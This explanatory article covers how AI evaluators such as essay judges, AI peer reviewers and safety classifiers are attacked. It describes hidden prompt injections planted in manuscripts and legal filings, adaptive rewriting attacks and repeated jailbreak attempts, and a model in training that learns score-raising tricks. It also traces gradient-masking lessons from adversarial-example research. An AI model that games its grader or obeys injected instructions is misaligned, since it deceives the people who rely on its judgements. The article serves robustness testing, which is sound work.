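# Testing the robustness of AI evaluators against static and adaptive attackers

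## What is an AI evaluator, and who tries to fool it?

An AI evaluator is a model that judges content by giving a score, preference, label or ranking. Teachers use such models to mark essays, employers use them to screen résumés, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, mostly because human graders are slower and cost more. The person or system being judged has a stake in the verdict, and may find it easier to fool the evaluator than to improve the work. An evaluator is robust to the extent that its verdicts stay correct when someone tries to fool it. Developers often test robustness with a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see the result and try again, so an evaluator that passes the test may still be easy to fool.

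### Kinds of evaluator

Suppose a school uses a language model to mark essays. The school gives the model instructions (the criteria, the scale, and perhaps a few marked examples) and a student's essay, and the model returns a mark. A language model prompted or trained for this kind of work is called a judge. It can give one essay a mark out of ten (pointwise judging), pick the better of two essays (pairwise), or rank a whole class's essays (listwise).

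The judging format changes the attacker's task. In pointwise judging, a student's essay needs a mark above some threshold. In pairwise judging, it only has to beat one other essay. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges show position bias, meaning that the order in which the two essays appear affects which one wins. In listwise judging, all the essays sit in the same input, so a sentence planted in one can also change how the others rank.

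If a developer uses the marks to train an essay-writing model, so that it becomes more likely to produce essays that score well, the marker is a reward model, meaning an evaluator whose scores train another model. A ranker orders documents, products or candidates by relevance or quality. The school might use one to search its archive of old essays. A ranker can be built from a listwise judge, though many rankers score each item separately and then sort. A safety classifier attaches a label such as "allowed" or "harmful", and an attacker usually wants it to let harmful content through. A typed decision model returns only a probability, an option from a fixed list or a level, with no free text. If the school's marker were of this type, it would return a grade and no comments. This limits what an attacker can make it output, but the grade can still be wrong.

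### Why instructions and content arrive together

Al Masoud and colleagues write a judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

X_n is the set of n items being evaluated, C is the evaluation context (instructions, criteria, examples), θ is the model's parameters, and R is the verdict. Judging is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2, and listwise when n > 2.

In this notation the essay and the instructions are separate arguments. A language model, however, works on one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software around the judge has to join the two texts, so for a single essay x the calculation is closer to

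R = P_θ(C ⊕ x)

where ⊕ means putting one text after another. If the student adds a sentence s, the model receives C ⊕ x ⊕ s. When s looks like an instruction to the marker, nothing in the arithmetic ties it to the student and not to the school. Developers do put markers between the parts of the input, and they train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text inside a document. But the markers are further tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is learned behaviour, which can fail on text unlike the training examples.

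A prompt injection is text placed in the content under evaluation that the model treats as an instruction. For research papers, *Publish to Perish* (2025), by Collu and colleagues, names the two competing instructions: the "reviewing prompt" from whoever asks for the review, and the "adversarial prompt" from the paper's author.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested the mechanism on questions so easy that wrong answers were unlikely to be ordinary errors. They made PDF files with multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about sums such as 1 + 2. At the top they added a line instructing the model to skip the question and give a particular answer, in black type in some files and in white type, invisible on the page, in others. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, marked a true sum as true when the file had no such line and as false when a line in either colour instructed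 it to. None of the models could detect the white text in screenshots of two of the files. The attack worked through the PDF's text layer, the stored characters that software extracts whatever their colour.

Courts face the same risk. According to Techdirt's *prompt injection* coverage, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned in 2025 that a tool summarising a brief reads the whole text layer and may not distinguish a court's standing order from instructions hidden in a filing. By August 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions in a filing, and after being caught, the plaintiff hid more in later filings.

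### The attackers and what they control

Whether an evaluator is safe depends on who is attacking it. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have.

People who submit work (students, researchers, job applicants, litigants) control every word of one document. They often get a single attempt and learn the outcome weeks later. A seller who wants a higher rank controls a product page or website but not the competing pages or the buyer's query. The seller has the large advantage of being able to edit the page at any time and check the rank again. Search-engine optimisation has long worked this way. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white text on a white background was already a ranking trick 25 years ago.

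A developer who wants a good benchmark score controls the model that writes all the answers. If the benchmark's judge is public, the developer can also run the judge privately as often as money allows and submit only the version of the model that scores best.

The remaining attacker can be a model in training, which need not intend to deceive. The model controls only its own outputs, but it receives a score on each of a very large number of attempts, and training reinforces whatever raised the score. If a certain style of opening paragraph earns an undeservedly high score, the model will tend to learn it.

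### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The best-documented manipulation by authors comes from scientific peer review. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 such papers, with the instructions in white or microscopic text. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three dictated an outline of the review, including which harmless weaknesses to mention. Many used nearly the same words. One author told the Blog of the APA, in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), that the idea came from a post on X.

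Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a neutral instruction would work equally well as a trap, and the hidden instructions all asked for praise. It is less clear how often the instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own trial, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism.

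Language models would certainly have read some of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey conducted after the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the responding reviewers whom the conference had forbidden to use a language model, 22.5% said they had used one anyway. People may under-report breaking a rule, so the true share could be higher.

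Lin's search in 2025 found no hidden prompts in published journal articles, though Lin warned that authors could remove them before publication. By November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis had confirmed that it retracted a paper containing such prompts for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) identifies the journal as *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. It also reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a different paper whose preprint had an instruction inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version of that paper does not contain the instruction, which is consistent with Lin's warning.

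Conferences responded early. ICML barred its reviewers from using language models, but in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), it still called the prompts an attempt to subvert review. It compared them to a bribe offered to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection, whether or not the co-authors knew, and the ICML chairs announced that they would run detectors on submissions. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion, and also holds the reviewer responsible if the prompt produces a favourable machine-written review. NeurIPS (2026), the third of the field's main conferences, prohibits injections and other attempts to manipulate reviewing.

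Conference organisers have also used this technique. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 for each submission and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review. This exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Hidden text could therefore still steer leading models in early 2026, at least when the request was innocuous, though a model that inserts two odd phrases might still ignore an instruction to praise the paper.

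NeurIPS set similar traps in the summer of 2026, which caused some confusion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

### Static, adaptive and transfer attacks

A static attack is fixed before the test and uses no feedback from the system. The sentences that authors copied from one another in 2025 are static attacks. Such attacks may be crude or ingenious, and they may work very well.

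An adaptive attack is designed for, or revised against, the particular system under test. A student might learn how the school filters out suspicious sentences and write one that passes the filter. Or the student might submit an essay, read the mark, change a paragraph and submit again, keeping whatever helped. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the same shift in peer review, from concealed sentences to experiments that repeatedly change a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback while leaving its scientific evidence alone. Such edits are answer-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same. If a student responds to a low mark by fixing the argument, the essay is better and deserves a higher mark, so the revision is not an attack.

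A student who can't practise on the school's judge could download a different one, revise the essay until it scores well there, and then hand it in. This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises an input against one model and then uses it unchanged on another. It succeeds to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

### What the attacker can see

The feedback an attacker gets depends on which of three levels of access they have. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient estimates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score, so the attacker can pick promising word substitutions without trying every one.

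An attacker who can see only scores submits an essay and gets back a number. This is slower, but the attacker can still learn from each score. If a new opening raises the score from 6.1 to 6.3, the attacker keeps it and tries another change, even though the essay still fails.

An attacker who sees only the final verdict gets "fail" both before and after changing the opening, and cannot tell that the new opening helped. The attacker must then search mostly without feedback until an edit happens to change the verdict, which takes more queries or a substitute model to practise on. Conference authors may have even less information, since they might not know whether a reviewer will use a model, or which one.

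*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rephrasing only a paper's abstract substantially raised the ratings AI reviewers gave, even though the science was unchanged and the attack required no knowledge of the reviewing model. The attack used no hidden text that a detector could find, and the changes were hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

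### Success rates and budgets

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of eligible test items on which it achieves its goal. Suppose the school collects 200 essays that deserve to fail. Its judge wrongly passes 20 of them without any attack, so only the 180 it fails are eligible. A static attack that appends the same sentence to each of the 180 turns 9 fails into passes, so its ASR is 9/180, or 5%.

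Now suppose an attacker gets up to ten tries at each essay and sees the mark after every try, and 99 of the 180 essays pass at least once. The success rate within k attempts is written ASR@k, so ASR@10 here is 55%. Some of the increase over a single try would come from repetition alone. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, ten tries without any learning would succeed on about 40% of the essays (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

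The limit of ten tries is the attack budget, which is the number of queries or the amount of computation or human time that the attacker may use on one target. Across the 180 essays, it allows at most 1,800 queries, which would cost $18 at one cent each. An ASR is hard to interpret without a budget, because a judge with an ASR of 55% after ten queries is much less robust than one that reaches 55% only after ten thousand.

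Gal reports both quantities. The strongest rewriting attack had an ASR of about 38%, and rewriting a ten-page paper took roughly five minutes and cost roughly $1. On a ten-point scale, the attack raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The ASR was above 50% among papers that the AI reviewer had initially marked for rejection, so the choice of which papers count as eligible changed the ASR by more than ten percentage points.

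## Why can a fixed set of attacks give a false picture?

The school's judge had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% against a fixed attack and 55% against an attacker with ten tries. The rates differ because a static test averages the results of attacks chosen in advance, while an adaptive attacker needs only one attack that works on a given essay.

### Two kinds of risk

Let s(x, a) be 1 if attack a succeeds on item x, and 0 if it fails. Items come from a distribution D, such as the essays that deserve to fail. The tester draws attacks from a fixed distribution Q, such as a public list with every entry equally likely. The static risk is then

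R_static = E_{x∼D} E_{a∼Q} [ s(x, a) ]

where E stands for an average. For an attacker with budget B, the adaptive risk is

R_adaptive(B) = E_{x∼D} [ max_{a∈A(B)} s(x, a) ]

where A(B) is the set of attacks that the attacker could find and try within the budget. The average over attacks has become a maximum, and the attacker can pick a different attack for every item.

If A(B) includes every attack on the tester's list, the adaptive risk is at least as large as the static risk, because the largest of a set of numbers is never below their average. The difference can be large even if the attacker invents no new attacks. Suppose the list has four sentences, each of which fools the judge on a different 5% of essays. The static risk is 5%, but an attacker who can try all four on each essay succeeds on 20%. The adaptive risk can be lower than the static risk if the attacker has never seen the list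 or can't try every attack on it.

Nobody can compute the maximum for a language model, since there are far too many possible texts. What a tester can do is run some search procedure f, which produces one attack f(x) for each item, and measure

R(f) = E_{x∼D} [ s(x, f(x)) ] ≤ R_adaptive(B)

The inequality holds because f(x) is only one member of A(B). A real search therefore gives a lower bound on the risk. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) sets out this reasoning for image classifiers. It takes the maximum over all images close enough to the original that the correct label stays the same. The matching restriction for essays is to allow only answer-preserving edits.

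Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true risk and the risk measured under an attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They also point out that a random test set gives the right error rate on average, but a particular search underestimates the risk, and testing more items doesn't correct this. So they suggest asking whether the search would have found a working attack if one existed. A search can miss one because of gradient masking, for example, in which a defence makes the attacker's gradients useless but leaves the model vulnerable to the same inputs.

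Adaptive attacks often have a much higher success rate than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate against each of several defences on one small model averaged 21.7% with fixed templates and 41.8% with adaptive attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Part of the gap comes from repetition alone, as with the school's ten tries. If each attempt on an item succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

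1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.02, a test that makes one attempt per item gives an attack success rate (ASR) of about 2%. An attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 64% in 50, and 98% in 200.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the same formula but warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or items that differ in difficulty. An adaptive attacker learns, so the tenth attempt should be better than the first, and the formula then gives only a baseline for what repetition would achieve without learning. Differences in difficulty can make the actual success rate much lower than the formula predicts. Suppose 90% of essays are immune and each attempt on the other 10% succeeds with probability 0.2. The average success rate per attempt over all essays is still 2%, but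 success within k attempts is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^k), which can never exceed 10%.

Dividing items into immune and vulnerable is an extreme case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead models the success probability as varying smoothly from item to item, following a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves on the range 0 to 1). The last column of the table applies the paper's formula to a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.02 (α = 0.4, β = 19.6).

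| Attempts per item | Every item has p = 0.02 | 90% immune, 10% have p = 0.2 | p varies smoothly, mean 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 40% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% | 62% |

A single-attempt test gives 2% in every column, so a developer can't tell from the average alone whether a persistent attacker will eventually fool the judge on a tenth of the essays or on nearly all of them.

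Real data look more like the last column. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content it should refuse. On each of 159 harmful requests, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, this chance usually shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a minority of requests had tiny success probabilities. The exception was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had no such group of requests and was jailbroken on every request within the sampling budget.

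The number of attempts also affects which attack looks more dangerous, so ranking attacks by a single attempt can lead a developer to prepare for the wrong one. Feng and colleagues compared an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals with a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes worked less often on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained attacker by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

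It is also hard to tell an immune request from one on which attacks rarely succeed. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and tried to predict the result of 1,000. For the random-letter attack on GPT-4.1-mini, estimating p separately for each request and putting it into the formula predicted 77%, but the true figure was 93%. One reason is that a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of p = 0, so the formula treats it as immune. Fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together gave 89%.

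Repeating a harmful request sometimes works without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small model, without changing the wording. When the model answered each request once, it refused them all. When it answered each one 100 times, a grading model counted at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of those may be grading errors, since the grader had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request. Similarly, if an evaluator's marks vary from one query to the next, a student may pass by resubmitting the same failing essay. A tester has to know how often that happens before attributing a pass to an attack.

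### What zero successes can establish

Suppose the school tries 300 attacks and none works. The true success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general form, 1 − α^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They use it to warn against calling a treatment harmless based on so little data.

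A limit of 1% on the success rate applies to a single attempt. If the true rate were 1% on every essay, an attacker with 90 independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

The limit also covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that always fails on a region of inputs that the test distribution almost never reaches, but that contains most real traffic. The test will nearly always find no failures, yet the model will fail most of the time in use. No number of further draws from the same test distribution fixes this. If the school's 300 attacks are all English sentences that ask for a high mark, their failure puts no limit on the success rate of attacks written in French,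 or of an essay that imitates the layout of the marking scheme. The school would need a separate reason to think that those attacks fail too.

Even for the sampled distribution, 300 attacks may amount to fewer than 300 independent trials. Public lists often contain many variants of a few templates, and if one variant fails, the others from the same template probably will too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 12 templates, 25 variants of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attacks provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

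Adaptive attacks require a different way of counting trials. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because the messages depend on one another. A second trial requires starting again with another person or random seed. A tester who reports "0 successes in 300 adaptive queries" therefore can't claim the 1% limit.

However, one failed campaign can be strong evidence that a system is strong if the attacker is known to be good. Kaur imagines a campaign that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. Fixed prompts that succeed once in 1,000 tries on a weak system, and half as often on a strong one, would have to fail about 4,400 times to provide as much evidence. These rates are invented, and a tester would have to measure the real ones on systems whose weaknesses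 are already known.

### Defences fitted to known attacks

So far we have treated the fixed distribution Q as unconnected to the system under test, but developers can read the public lists of attacks as easily as attackers can. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that defences are commonly tested on published jailbreaks and injections, which worked on some earlier model when they first appeared. If a developer adjusts a defence until those strings stop working, the strings no longer measure how it handles attacks in general. One defence in the study uses a protective prompt that its designers optimised against previously generated attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that carefully tuning a prompt can block a fixed set of attacks but does not protect against new ones.

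Training a model on known attacks can go wrong in a similar way, because the attacks share features unrelated to their purpose and the model can learn to react to those features. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using inputs that contained no attack. They gave two harmless exam questions in one prompt to a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a method for defending against prompt injection. The model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the training, it refused the second question only 4% of the time. Attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came late. Adding a single word that is common in attacks, such as "override", also increased wrongful refusals.

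These false alarms don't directly show that the model misses attacks. But a model that relies on position or vocabulary may be less likely to flag an attack that comes early and uses ordinary words. An adaptive attacker can find such an attack by trying a few variations.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that, even without an adaptive attacker, a change of subject was enough to make detectors miss attacks or flag harmless text. Detectors are separate models that screen text for injections. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on test data resembling its training data, but flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) Adding tricky harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts of the same style, but most remained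 on the prompts from public sources. Another detector caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in the programming category.

Mixing many public datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 datasets, six with only attacks and five with only harmless text. A detector trained on that mixture could score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. The benchmark therefore includes tests on a whole dataset that was held out of training.

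Fixed attacks also become outdated. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent encounters planted instructions while handling tasks such as banking and messaging. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard injection template on two recent models. It succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% with Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with a reported 30.7% with the older GPT-4o-mini. The setups differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The template's success rate alone also can't show whether the newer models resist injections better in general or have learned to recognise this template and similar ones.

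A list can also leave out whole classes of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis note that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes in one taxonomy of injection techniques. A model is only as robust as it is against the technique that works best on it. If the list omits that technique, the ASR will not change when the weakness gets worse or when a developer fixes it.

### Scores as feedback

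Everything above applies to chatbots and agents as well as to evaluators, but evaluators have the added problem that their normal output can guide an attacker. A judge's score shows whether each edit helped, while a chatbot's refusal usually reveals little about how close the attacker came.

Suppose a student can word each of ten passages in four ways, and the essay passes only with the best wording of all ten. If the student sees only "pass" or "fail", the search could take up to 4^10 attempts, or about a million. If the student sees the score, and each passage contributes to it separately, the student can settle one passage at a time. Submitting the original and then trying the three alternatives for each passage takes 31 attempts. With real judges, the effect of one passage can depend on another, but even a rough score lets the student skip most of the combinations.

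Gradient-free attacks on image classifiers use the same idea. Uesato and colleagues nudged every pixel at once in a random pattern, then nudged every pixel the opposite way, and compared the two scores to see which direction was better. They averaged the results over several random patterns, took a step, and repeated the process. An attacker can't change an essay by such small amounts, but can still compare the scores of two wordings and keep the better one.

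Random variation in the scores slows this down. If a judge's mark for the same essay typically varies by 0.3 (one standard deviation), a rise of 0.2 after one edit could easily be chance. The student would have to submit each version about 18 times before a true difference of 0.2 was two standard errors above zero. Someone running a public judge at home could easily do this, but a student allowed only one submission could not.

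Hiding the score helps, though an attacker can sometimes reconstruct one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on AI agents that uses only whether an injection worked. It tries the same injection with several different user requests and counts the successes. Because a single success could be luck, the attacker uses the count to identify which injections work reliably and are worth developing. Someone attacking a pairwise judge could similarly enter an essay against 20 others and count the wins. If a typed decision model returns a probability, the attacker doesn't need to do this, because every answer is already a graded score.

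Comparisons also reduce the number of points an attacker has to gain. An essay that deserves 4 needs two extra points to reach a pass mark of 6, but one that scores 7.0 against a rival's 7.2 needs slightly more than 0.2 to win. Suppose an edit adds 0.3 points to the weaker essay in every pair. It reverses 7.5% of the verdicts if the gaps between the two scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4 points, and 60% if they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. The rewriting attack that Gal measured added more points on average than the largest gap in that narrower range.

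Close contests are common where evaluators matter most, such as among the top applicants for a job or the first few results of a product search. An attacker who can choose where to compete will also look for them. The same edit would have a much lower ASR on a test set of pairs with an obvious winner, which testers may prefer because no one would dispute the correct verdict.

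## What did research on adversarial examples learn about testing?

Researchers working on image classifiers found the gap between fixed and adaptive tests years before language models were used as judges. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defences and detectors and broke or weakened 30 of them. Most had looked strong in their designers' own tests.

### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

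In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues showed that an attacker could change a picture so slightly that it looked the same to a person, yet a neural network would give it a different label. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. If x is the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier, then x′ is an adversarial example when

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

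The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any one pixel. For small photographs, a common limit is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit makes testing much easier because testers know the correct answer in advance. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel changes by more than 8. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly under attack.

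The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2017. It needs the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label, and use its gradient to find the direction in which each pixel should change to raise it.
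3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat, often for hundreds of steps.

In symbols, each step is

x_{i+1} = Proj( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)) )

where Proj is the fourth step. The attacker chooses the loss, and much of the work in adapting an attack consists of choosing a better one.

### Ten detectors

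By 2017, many researchers had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but has to develop attacks on a copy trained on different data.

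Two of the detectors learned to recognize attacks from examples. After Carlini and Wagner trained them on the output of a strong attack, the detectors caught about 98% of new digit images altered by the same attack. To beat one of them, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh label, "adversarial", which the function returns whenever the detector flags an image. They then ran their usual attack on the merged function, aiming for one of the ten ordinary labels, so that any success would fool both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

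The most effective detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a loss function that gradient descent could not optimise well. They replaced it with the summed loss of several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. The detector did make attacks harder, because the changes to photographs had to be about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

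*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences, including detectors, were not significantly harder to fool than the individual defences.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also stop an attack by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier computes s = a − b and labels the image "cat" if s is above zero. A picture of a cat has a = 0.52 and b = 0.50, so s = 0.02 and the label is correct. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03. Lowering a and raising b both reduce s, so PGD soon reaches a = 0.49 and b = 0.53, where s = −0.04 and the label changes to "dog".

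The developer now rounds s to two decimal places. The rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there. PGD starting from the original picture never moves, and after a thousand steps the tester records a failed attack. But the picture with a = 0.49 and b = 0.53 is still within the limit, and the classifier still labels it a dog.

An attacker who lowers *a* by 0.01 will see the rounded score fall from 0.02 to 0.01, and can continue from there. Removing the rounding and attacking the original classifier also works. Even random guessing would work, because more than a fifth of the pictures within the limit are classified as "dog".

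Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. Seven depended on it. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes and found a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally, but computes the gradient as if the operation were a similar, smooth one.
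- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices, so that the gradient from a single run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that repeat a calculation many times. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had measured a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, but an attack using the smooth approximation reduced this to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they had thought it computationally impossible to attack over more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced the accuracy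 to 0%. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The other two defences withstood their attacks, and both used adversarial training, discussed below.

### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Designers responded to these results by testing their defences adaptively. Almost none had done so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences, most of which had already been tested adaptively, and reduced the robustness of every one. The table gives six of their results on CIFAR-10.

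| Defence | How the new attack fitted it | Designers' robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Removed numerically unstable operations at the end of the network | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Took larger steps and more of them, restarted, then added a different kind of attack | 48% | 0% |
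| Mixup inference | Included the defence's random mixing of images in every gradient | about 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Averaged the gradient over 40 random masks | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Aimed at each wrong label in turn | 55% | 37% |

The perturbation limit was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01. Some defences kept part of their accuracy, but that doesn't always mean the defence helped. The network used with mixup inference had a robust accuracy of 42.5% even without the defence.

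Several of the designers' tests failed for simple reasons. The attacks used to test the ensemble diversity defense stopped after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size, and to 10% by running 250 steps, before they tried any new attack.

Other tests used a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each label its own detector and picks the label with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack meant to raise the highest score among the wrong labels, but the attack could do this by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

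Researchers found that one classifier mislabelled some unaltered images 5–10% of the time because of its own randomness, so an attacker could beat it just by resubmitting one of those images until it made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported on every defence they selected, and the designers of 12 of them confirmed the results.

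### How to tell that an attack is broken

A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack has a fault. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist to help testers tell the difference. The checklist starts with a precise threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Under this principle, a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small secret, such as an encryption key. The secret has to be easy to replace, and attackers must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A school that follows this principle would assume that students know its judge's instructions. It could still make a fresh random choice for each essay, as long as the judge stays secure when students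 know how the school makes that choice.

The tester then designs attacks for this defence. The tester also reports accuracy without any attack, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks makes the classifier mislabel it. They also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

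Several checks can reveal a faulty attack:

- Allowing larger changes should never reduce the success rate. With no limit, the attack should always succeed.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Once it has enough steps, doubling the number should make no difference.
- An attack that uses the gradient should beat random guessing and attacks that see only the model's outputs.
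- The attack should work on an undefended model, or on one that is already known to be weak.

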